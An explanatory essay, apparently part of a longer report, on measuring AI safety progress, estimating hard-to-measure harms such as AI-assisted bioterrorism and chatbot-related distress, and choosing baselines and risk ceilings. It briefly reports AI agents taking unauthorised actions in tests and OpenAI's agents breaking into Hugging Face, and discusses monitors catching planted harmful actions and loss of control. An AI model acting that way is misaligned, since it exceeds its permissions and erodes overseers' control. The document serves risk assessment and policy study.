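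But the change of units would also have lowered A's ratio from 10 to 1, so a ratio of 1 can't show whether safety has kept up. The ratio also doesn't measure how large the gains are. A method that raised safety by 0.1 points and capability by 0.001 would have a ratio of 100 and rank above both A and B, although it achieved almost nothing.

Measuring a whole company's progress adds another difficulty. In the invented example below, the share of attacks that a developer's filters stop rises from 90% to 95%. Over the same period, its best model's score on a capability index rises from 150 to 165, and the length of task the model can complete rises from 4 hours to 16.

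| Measure of safety | Measure of capability | Growth in safety | Growth in capability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks stopped | Index score | 1.06× | 1.10× | Fell behind |
| Attacks needed for one success | Index score | 2× | 1.10× | Moved ahead |
| Attacks needed for one success | Length of task | 2× | 4× | Fell behind |

All three rows describe the same filters and model. An attacker used to need 10 attempts on average for one success and now needs 20, which is the same change as going from 90% to 95%. The developer would naturally publish the second row.

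Choosing the measures in advance would prevent some of this, but the index would still be a problem because it has no natural zero. Subtracting 140 from every score would keep the order of the models and the distances between them the same, but the developer's scores would become 10 and 25. Capability would then have grown 2.5-fold, and the second row would change from "moved ahead" to "fell behind".

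METR's figure avoids this particular problem because it compares an index's growth with its own earlier growth. The speed-up is 1.9 times regardless of where the index's zero is set or how large a point is. It might therefore seem reasonable to ask whether progress on safety has also become 1.9 times as fast.

That answer can still depend on the scale. Suppose experts need one hour to break a developer's safeguards in the first year, two hours in the second and four in the third. Measured in hours, the safeguards improved by one and then by two, so progress on safety became twice as fast and kept up with capability. But the time doubled once each year, so measured in doublings, progress didn't speed up. Neither scale is wrong, because an extra hour matters more when the attacker is an amateur who gives up easily, while a doubling may matter more when the attacker is an organisation that can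 hire more people.

### Setting required levels instead

A better approach is to choose a set of safety measures and decide what level each must reach before a model has particular abilities. This avoids having to convert safety and capability into the same unit.

| Safety measure | Required when models do research under close supervision | Required when models complete week-long tasks alone |
|---|---|---|
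| Expert time to break the misuse safeguards | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| Planted harmful actions that the monitors catch | 90% | 99% |
| Agent actions screened before they happen | 95% | 100% |
| Test runs with an unauthorised action | Fewer than 1 in 100 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

The developer must pass every row. If its filters held for 200 hours but its monitors caught only 80% of planted actions, it would fail at either level. An average could hide that failure because the strong filters would offset the weak monitors, even though a filter against biology questions does nothing to stop an agent from stealing credentials. An outsider could use Anthropic's figures for August 2026 to confirm that the company's main internal platform passed the third row at both levels, but the public figure for blocked actions would not be enough to judge the second row.

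The capability levels should describe what models can do. Evaluators could still use a general index, or a model's pretraining loss, to decide when to test for those abilities. This avoids assuming that a certain score always brings a certain danger.

Once developers know the required levels, they will try to reach them as cheaply as possible. Some will do so by training models on tasks that resemble the tests. Evaluators should therefore keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. When they introduce a new test, they should run both it and the old one on the same models, so they can tell whether a better score comes from a safer model or an easier test. The measures will also miss dangers that nobody has thought of, which is a good reason to add new measures after unexpected incidents.

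Setting the levels requires judgement. Evaluators might disagree about whether monitors should catch 99% or 99.9% of planted actions, and the answer depends on how much harm the missed actions could do. But with a published table, people can see the disagreement before anyone knows whether the developer will pass. A company that wanted to lower a requirement would have to do so publicly and explain why.

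This approach also makes it easy to tell whether safety is keeping up, by comparing dates. If a developer's models reach the second capability level in March and its safeguards met all the requirements for that level in January, safety is two months ahead. If the safeguards aren't ready until June, safety is three months behind, and the developer should have held the models back.

Suppose models used to take 12 months to get from one capability level to the next, and improving the monitors enough for the next level takes 9 months. At the old pace, the monitors would be ready three months early. If capability now grows 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates, the next level arrives after a little over 6 months and the monitors are nearly three months late, even though the people building them work as quickly as before. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, the monitors would be ready just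 in time. At three times the old pace, they would be five months late.

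## Estimating harms that are poorly measured

Setting required levels for safeguards, weighing costs against expected harm and enforcing a risk ceiling all require an estimate of the harm, but nobody has a reliable estimate for several of the most serious harms.

### Why the numbers are missing

Nobody has ever lost control of an advanced AI system on a catastrophic scale, so there are no cases to count. Attempts to make weapons with AI are rare, and the people involved hide what they are doing. Emotional dependence on chatbots and the erosion of shared knowledge develop slowly among millions of people, many of whom would have been lonely or misinformed anyway. Information about other harms exists, but nobody collects it. For example, hospital staff may never ask a patient admitted in a mental health crisis about chatbots.

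| Why the harm is poorly measured | Example | What a judge could measure |
|---|---|---|
| It has never happened | Loss of control | Unauthorised actions in tests, near misses |
| It is rare and hidden | Biological weapons | How much AI helps novices with similar but safe tasks |
| It is diffuse and slow | Emotional dependence | Wellbeing of people with more or less access to a chatbot |
| Nobody collects the data | Fraud using cloned voices | Answers to a new question on crime reports |

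Uncollected data is the easiest of these problems to fix, because a government can add a question to a form. The other three require either expert judgement or a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm. Leaving a harm out of the calculation treats it as zero, which is usually the least plausible estimate.

### What a controlled trial can rule out

At the end of 2024, research on whether AI increases biological risk was at an early stage and often speculative, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Most of the evidence came from written tests, which can't show whether a person with an AI model can do more in a laboratory.

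In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus the best AI models of the day, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

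Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

That interval is wide enough to support very different decisions. Suppose novices with only the internet cause $100 million of expected harm a year, and the harm rises in proportion to their success at such tasks. AI would add $42 million at the central estimate and $162 million at the top of the interval, but would reduce the harm by $26 million at the bottom. A $100 million safeguard that removed all the added harm would be worth buying if the top figure were right, but not if the central one were. Someone weighing costs against benefits should average over the whole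 range, while someone enforcing a limit on risk should focus mostly on the upper end.

A developer could truthfully report that the trial found no significant difference in completion, but this would be weak reassurance. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Based on a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, and about 1,500 in each group for the same chance of detecting a 1.42-fold rise. Every participant would need laboratory space for weeks.

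Measuring partial progress is a cheaper way to get more information. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that AI did help. But an unfinished virus can't hurt anyone, so progress on these steps is a less direct measure of harm.

The trial could also overstate or understate the risk. Participants got a laboratory and materials for free, while real attackers would have to find their own. But 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and a determined attacker might use the models better. The models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case.

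One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body of AI developers and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, so nobody could have swapped it for a more convenient one. The 1.42 figure deserves less trust because it comes from an analysis the researchers chose later.

Trials can also measure some slow harms. Researchers could pay randomly chosen volunteers to stop using a chatbot for a month, as economists have done with Facebook, and compare their wellbeing with that of people who kept using it. This would work less well for measuring the erosion of shared knowledge. If AI-generated falsehoods fill the news, the volunteers who gave up chatbots will read them too, so the two groups will look alike however much harm AI has done.

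### Why prevalence is not harm

Developers can estimate how many of their own users show signs of distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every 100 million weekly users, that would be 70,000, 150,000 and 150,000 people, with some overlap between the groups.

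These are large numbers, but they don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because OpenAI gave no comparison group. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning in a week. If the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots is also 150, ChatGPT may make no difference. If their rate is 200, ChatGPT may be helping. If it is 100, there are 50 extra cases among users, but these wouldn't prove harm, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress.

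Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't is hard because non-users leave no conversations to search. Researchers would have to ask both groups the same survey questions. OpenAI could more easily test a particular safeguard, such as its reminders to take breaks, by giving it to a random half of users and surveying both halves several months later.

Detection errors matter a lot when a condition is this rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are in danger. A detector that finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag about 180 people, more than half of whom are not in danger. OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces false positives and that small changes in method can greatly change its estimates. OpenAI also wrote, when describing its later work on the problem, that warning signs can be subtle and spread across many messages, so the system must also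 miss some people.

Prevalence is still a good guide to how many people a safeguard needs to reach. Even if ChatGPT caused none of the distress, its answers could help or harm a very large number of vulnerable people.

### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

When nobody can observe an entire event, analysts can estimate each step that leads to it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Their models combine four factors:

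expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, they cause $10 million of harm a year. If AI raises all four numbers by half, the annual harm rises about fivefold to $51 million, although no single increase looks alarming.

In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm. But Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine models. The team also used language models to simulate experts, and their estimates gave a lower total risk than the human experts' did. The work is more useful for finding the steps where AI helps attackers most.

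Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a similar model of one person, or a very small group, causing an epidemic. He asks what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them to plan an attack. For biologists with laboratory PhDs, his central estimates without such AI are:

150,000 people × 20% able to make the virus × 67% able to carry out the plan × 0.3 in a million who try × 20% chance of an epidemic = 0.12% a year

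The table does the same multiplication for his other groups.

| Group | Yearly chance of an epidemic without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory PhDs | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Other people | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 1.14% |

Righetti's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every step, give similar totals of 0.15% and 1.05%. Most of the added risk comes from people who could not have made the virus before, so a safeguard that stops novices would do more good than one that restricts professional biologists.

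The model also shows which assumptions matter most. Righetti assumes that if attacks became easier, the proportion of people outside the PhD group who attempt one would double. This assumption accounts for nearly half of the increase, and without it the total with AI would be about 0.69%. Yet the evidence on how many people would attempt an attack is, in his view, among the weakest in the model. His 90% interval for the yearly risk with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13%.

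The laboratory trial was too small to measure a modest effect, but it helps show whether AI had reached Righetti's threshold of 10 percentage points. The approximate 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. A 10-point rise therefore seems unlikely for mid-2025 models, at least on the trial's tasks, which differed from making influenza.

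### How far experts disagree

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) to make their own estimates with his model. Their median estimate was 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it, fairly close to his. But they had read a draft of his reasoning, which may have drawn their answers towards his. Even so, some of their 90% ranges for the same quantity did not overlap.

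Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed a larger group, including 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The researchers then found that AI had already matched such a team on the test, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030.

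Experts also thought that safeguards would work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports their estimates for another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Their median risk estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if developers prevented jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. A developer could not take credit for all of that reduction, because part of it depends on DNA companies.

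A median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

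As with the negligence formula, people who disagree about the risk can still agree on a precaution. If the outbreak would cost $1 trillion, a $50 million safeguard that cuts the risk by a tenth for a year is worth buying for anyone who puts the risk above 0.05%, which includes more than half of the forecasters.

The average of expert estimates can point to a different decision from the median. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 10%, the median is 0.1% but the average is about 1.1%. Since expected harm depends on the average, one expert can determine the result. A developer that relies on a survey of experts should publish all the answers and explain how it combined them.

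The laboratory trial was a rare chance to check forecasts of this kind. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists expected 40% and superforecasters 16%, though the groups were small. The earlier panel expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did, while this one overestimated how well people with AI would do in the laboratory, so no simple correction would fix both errors.

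Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Their answers also moved closer together. The new evidence may have persuaded them, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may just have followed the group.

### Incidents and near misses

An incident database contains harms that somebody noticed, connected with AI and chose to report. A chatbot that insults a customer may make the news within hours, but a successful theft of a model may never become public. Slow harms are also likely to be missing, because they don't happen on a particular day.

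As with OpenAI's own incident reports, a count can rise simply because people report a larger share of incidents. If incidents fall from 100 one year to 80 the next, but the share reported rises from 20% to 50%, the number of reports doubles from 20 to 40.

Evaluators can estimate how many incidents went unrecorded by comparing two independent lists. Suppose a developer logs 40 incidents, outside researchers find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The researchers found 12 of the developer's 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all incidents, the true total is 100, and 42 are on neither list. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. But if the same conspicuous incidents tend to end up on both lists, the true total is higher than this estimate.

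Near misses are especially useful for estimating the risk of a harm that has never happened. American nuclear regulators study events at power stations that could have led to a damaged reactor core, and estimate the chance that the remaining protections would have failed too. If there are 10 near misses in a year, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the risk of a catastrophe that year was about 1%.

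Nobody has good estimates of how often the protections against losing control of AI fail. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an analyst could list what else would have had to go wrong before people lost control of them, but would have to guess how likely each of those failures was. The list is still useful, because one incident in which agents got past three of four protections may be more worrying than ten in which they got past one.

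Companies will report fewer near misses if each report brings bad publicity or a fine. American aviation addresses this with a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that protects pilots from some penalties if they promptly report an unintentional mistake. A similar system for AI might reveal more near misses, but it would have to exclude serious or deliberate violations so that developers couldn't use it to avoid punishment.

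### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still consistent with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the true failure rate could therefore still be about 0.3%.

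| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Anthropic's monitor screened more than a billion decisions in August 2026. At that scale, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3 million failures a month. To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion decisions, a developer would need about 3 billion tests with no failures.

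The tests must also be independent. If a developer writes 50 versions of each of 20 scenarios, but the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the 1,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 20, and the true failure rate across scenarios could be as high as 14%.

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and no AI catastrophe happened in the following four years. By the same arithmetic, if the yearly risk had been constant, this record would rule out only risks above about 53% a year. The record is even weaker evidence about future risk, because the models are becoming more capable.

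Developers can learn more from each test by concentrating on difficult cases. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a serious crisis, and a model handles 8% of those conversations badly. That makes 8 failures per million conversations. Measuring that rate through random testing would take hundreds of thousands of conversations. The calculation works only if the test cases resemble real crises and failures in other conversations are negligible. OpenAI deliberately chooses mental health tests that are harder than usual, so its error rates on them can't be used in this calculation.

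Another approach is to test separate protections and multiply their estimated failure rates. If three protections each pass 1,000 tests, each could still fail 0.3% of the time, but all three would fail together less than once in 30 million attempts if their failures were independent. If the same trick defeats all three, the combined failure rate could still be 0.3%. Very small probabilities in a risk model often depend on an untested assumption that failures are independent.

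### Does the test measure the harm?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. A driving theory exam, for example, is a valid measure of whether someone knows the rules of the road, but a much less valid measure of whether they can park.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, which was a particular problem for concepts such as harmlessness. The review covers papers published up to 2024 and leaves out tests that developers released without peer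 review, so developers' own safety tests may be better or worse.

The virology test is a poor measure of how much a model helps a beginner, though it may be a valid measure of what an expert can get from one. Models that score well can answer difficult questions written by experts, and Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly because of such scores. Yet people with those models did not complete the core tasks more often than people without them. Novices may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer, and the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

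Another problem is that the size of an improvement can depend on the measure, as in OpenAI's work on mental health. On an automated test of difficult conversations, the share of GPT-5's responses that fell short dropped from 73% to 8% after an update, a reduction of 89%. In real conversations, OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired responses. These figures need not agree, because they cover different conversations and use different comparisons. But all three measure whether the model responded as OpenAI and its advisers wanted, not whether users were better off afterwards.

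Clinicians reviewing these and similar responses agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people each labelled a random half of the responses as undesirable. If experts disagree this often about which responses are good, a small improvement in the score may mean little.

### Choosing a proxy and retiring it

A proxy needs to meet several conditions before a developer or regulator relies on it:

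- Someone has written down how the proxy leads to a specific harm, so that others can dispute each step.
- It has predicted the harm, or something close to it, in at least one study.
- It doesn't change much when only something else changes, such as the number of users, the effort put into reporting or, as with many safety benchmarks, general capability.
- It is precise enough to detect a change that would affect the decision.
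- People outside the company can repeat the measurement, and the company can't easily improve the result without reducing the harm.

Few proxies for AI harms will meet all of these conditions. The laboratory trial does well on the first and last but poorly on precision. OpenAI's weekly prevalence figures would fail the third, because they could rise if more people in distress started using ChatGPT, even if it harmed nobody. An imperfect proxy may still be worth using when the alternative is to ignore the harm, but the required safeguards should then have a larger margin for error.

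The people who choose a proxy should also decide in advance when to stop using it. Good reasons to stop include nearly every model getting the top score, developers having trained their models on the test, and a better study having shown that the proxy doesn't predict the harm. The route to the harm can also change. For example, if automated laboratories let customers order experiments online, novices' manual skill will matter less, and a trial of that skill will miss much of the danger.

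A reasonable rule is to keep the safeguards that a proxy has triggered until better evidence shows they are unnecessary. An unwelcome result isn't a good reason to stop using the proxy. When AI matched the virologists, a developer could have dismissed the test as a poor measure of real danger. The later trial partly supported that view, but the developer would not have known this at the time.

When a developer replaces a measure, it should run the old and new ones side by side for a while, as with safety tests. OpenAI warns that its future estimates of distress may not be comparable with earlier ones because its methods will change. If its estimate of suicidal planning fell from 0.15% to 0.10% after the change, readers could not tell whether fewer users were in danger or the new method had missed more of them. Applying both methods to the same week of conversations would show roughly how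 much of the drop came from the change in method.

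## Choosing a baseline and a tolerable level of risk

Even if we know that cyberattacks will do $150 million of harm a year once a new model is out, we can't yet judge whether its developer did enough to prevent them. Someone also has to decide what to compare that harm with and how much of it people should have to accept.

### Three baselines for one model

Suppose cyberattacks in one country would do $100 million of harm a year if nobody had AI. When the developer's previous model was the best available, the harm was $130 million a year. Rivals' newer models have since raised it to $145 million, and the developer's new model would raise it to $150 million.

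| Baseline | Harm at the baseline | Harm the new model seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | $100 million | $50 million |
| The developer's previous model | $130 million | $20 million |
| The models rivals already offer | $145 million | $5 million |

All three answers are correct. The comparison with a world without AI shows how much harm AI has added in total, but it attributes to the newest model harm that other companies' models already do. The comparison with the previous model makes an equally dangerous successor look harmless, even if the previous model was already too dangerous. The comparison with rivals shows how much harm the developer could prevent by holding its model back, but the result depends on how careless the rivals are.

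Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest limiting the increase in risk for harms that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, and the total risk for new harms, such as loss of control. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. They leave open whether the baseline should include existing AI systems. They also warn that if companies include the models they expect from rivals in the baseline, each may be reckless because it expects the others to be.

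Developers haven't settled the question either. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of their safety policies, found them inconsistent about whether the baseline includes modern AI. For example, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, but another part of its framework lets it adjust its safeguards to those of its rivals.

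### Policies that look to competitors

In October 2025, the safety frameworks of at least six companies referred in some way to rivals' models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

| Company | What it compares its model with | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival's model that passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | It might lower its own safeguards, because its added risk "would be small" |
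| OpenAI | A rival's model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards | It could adjust its safeguards if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" |
| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar abilities and weaker security | It may lower its recommended security level |
| Meta | A world without this particular model | The model is "critical" only if the threat scenario would not happen without it |
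| Microsoft | Available tools, including models that anyone can download | It considers the extra help its model gives |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, possibly including AI models | It looks for "material" extra help |

These clauses are fairly new. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The company broadened the exception in October 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind added theirs in 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the policy in the table.

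OpenAI attaches the most conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions stop OpenAI from becoming the worst developer, but it could still be only slightly better than the worst.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can make the comparison reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed a threshold, and it would know much less about a rival's model. A rival may also keep some of its safeguards secret. A company that overestimates a competitor's model or underestimates its safeguards will lower its own protections for no good reason. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

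### How small increases add up

Suppose each new model is 5% riskier than the last. After ten releases, the risk is about 1.63 times its starting level (1.05¹⁰).

| Releases | Increase over the previous model | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 22% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 5% | 165% |

A rule that allowed each model to be at most 10% riskier than the last would never stop this developer, but one that capped risk at 20% above its starting level would stop it at the fourth release.

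The increases come faster when companies use one another's models as the baseline. If five developers each release two models a year, and each release raises the highest level of risk so far by 5%, the risk rises by 63% in a year. Each company can truthfully report that it made only two small additions. A 5% increase is far too small for current tests to detect. The results of the laboratory trial with novices, for instance, were consistent with anything from AI reducing their success by a quarter to AI more than doubling it.

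A fixed baseline prevents this, but it has two problems. Both attackers and defenders use AI, so after a few years nobody will know how much harm cyberattacks would have done without AI. A cap on the total also has to be divided among companies. If two careless developers have already used up the 20%, a careful newcomer would have to stay out of the market unless the regulator made the first two reduce their risk.

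### When marginal risk is the right question

The best argument for comparing a model with its rivals is that withholding it prevents little harm if people can get an equally good one elsewhere. Suppose 100 criminals use a developer's model to write malicious software, and a rival offers an equally capable model without filters. If 90 of the criminals would switch to it, a filter that stops all 100 prevents only about a tenth of the harm it appears to prevent. The developer could do more good by spending the filter's budget on safety research.

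Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Nobody knows how many people would try to build a biological weapon next year, but a trial can compare what novices achieve with and without a model. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar problem for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI but can't tell how often either is right. Comparing the two can show whether the AI adds risk, although the old process may itself have been unsafe.

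The argument about switching is strongest for misuse, but even there it depends on attackers knowing about the rival's model, being able to switch easily and gaining nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think attackers probably would gain from using both, because the models may have different strengths. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because a chatbot that gives dangerous health advice endangers its own users whatever another company's chatbot does. It is weaker still for loss of control, because two models that each have a 1% chance of causing it create a combined risk of about 2%.

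*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI developers with a virus laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic and excuses itself because other laboratories are careless too. A commenter argues that with three to ten frontier developers, one company's marginal risk should be only 3 to 10 times smaller than the total. This is roughly right when each company's risk is small. But if three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 99.2%, and removing one developer would lower it only to 96%. That developer's marginal risk would be 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total. A company can therefore more easily describe its own contribution as small when its rivals are more dangerous.

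Some courts have rejected the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would be enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the man would have become ill even if he had never worked there, but some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable.

A developer should report its risk against both the models now available and a fixed baseline without modern AI. The comparison with current models shows whether holding a model back would help, and the fixed baseline shows the public how much risk has built up. A company that weakens its safeguards because of a rival should also press for a rule that binds them both. Anthropic's old policy included a promise to do this.

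### What other industries tolerate

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces companies' current capability thresholds to these commitments. But a capability threshold doesn't state how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave almost every company less than 10% for defining its risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%. None of the companies combined a severity with a probability. For example, xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but xAI gives no probability for either.

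Regulators of older industries do set probabilities.

| Regulator | Risk | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain | Death of a worker | Intolerable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public | Intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| HSE | Death of either | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, United States | Serious damage to a reactor core | At most 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
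| Federal Aviation Administration, United States | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | At most 1 in a billion per flight hour |

The British limits are for the worst cases, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) notes that they "rarely bite". Construction workers, for example, faced a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 21,000 at the time, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Between the intolerable and broadly acceptable levels, a company must still reduce the risk until the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If the risk is above the limit, the company must act "almost irrespective of cost", according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites. A developer that only kept its risk just under the limit would therefore not satisfy a British inspector.

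The American core-damage target is a more practical substitute for broader goals, such as the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. The regulator uses a stricter target of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for a large, early release of radioactive material.

The aircraft figure came from accident records. According to European certification guidance, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore aimed for at most one serious accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion flight hours. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar risk budget for AI, with a limit on how much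 risk each component of a system may add.

### Why more deaths mean a lower limit

A limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish between many small accidents and one enormous one. If everyone on Earth faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed by AI each year, this could mean about 800,000 separate deaths every year, or a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that all 8 billion people die together. The individual risk is the same in both cases, but most people would consider the second much worse, partly because nobody would be left to recover.

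Regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people. HSE treats an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch limit for nuclear plants, which Koessler and colleagues describe, falls faster than the number of deaths rises. It allows a yearly probability of

1 in 100,000 ÷ N², for an accident that kills 10 × N people

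For comparison, the middle column below shows a limit that keeps the expected number of deaths constant.

| Deaths in one accident | Constant expected deaths | Dutch rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 quadrillion |

For an accident that kills 50 people, the Dutch rule allows a probability of 1 in 2.5 million, 500 times stricter than the British limit. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. A regulator could therefore find a precedent for almost any limit on AI risk.

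A government this averse to large accidents might spend most of its safety budget on preventing a single accident that would kill 1,000 people, and neglect road crashes that kill more people in total.

### Do these numbers suit AI?

By these standards, some proposals for AI are extremely permissive. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the AI Futures Project's example of a 1% monthly ceiling would expose people to a yearly risk of death about 1,100 times Britain's limit for the public. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that the British limit would work for AI.

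Older industries can check their safety targets against their accident records. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged five reactor cores, and the world's nuclear plants have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. That is about one damaged core in every 4,000 reactor-years, so the industry has done worse than the American target. Nobody could make a similar check for an AI catastrophe, because even ten years without one would be very little evidence that developers had met their target.

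Accidents in those industries also have a limited reach. A plane crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, and American nuclear regulators apply their goals to people living within 1 mile or 50 miles of a plant. A cyberattack or an engineered virus could affect people anywhere. HSE warns that its limit for 50 deaths may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, though both resemble a chemical accident much more than losing control of AI does.

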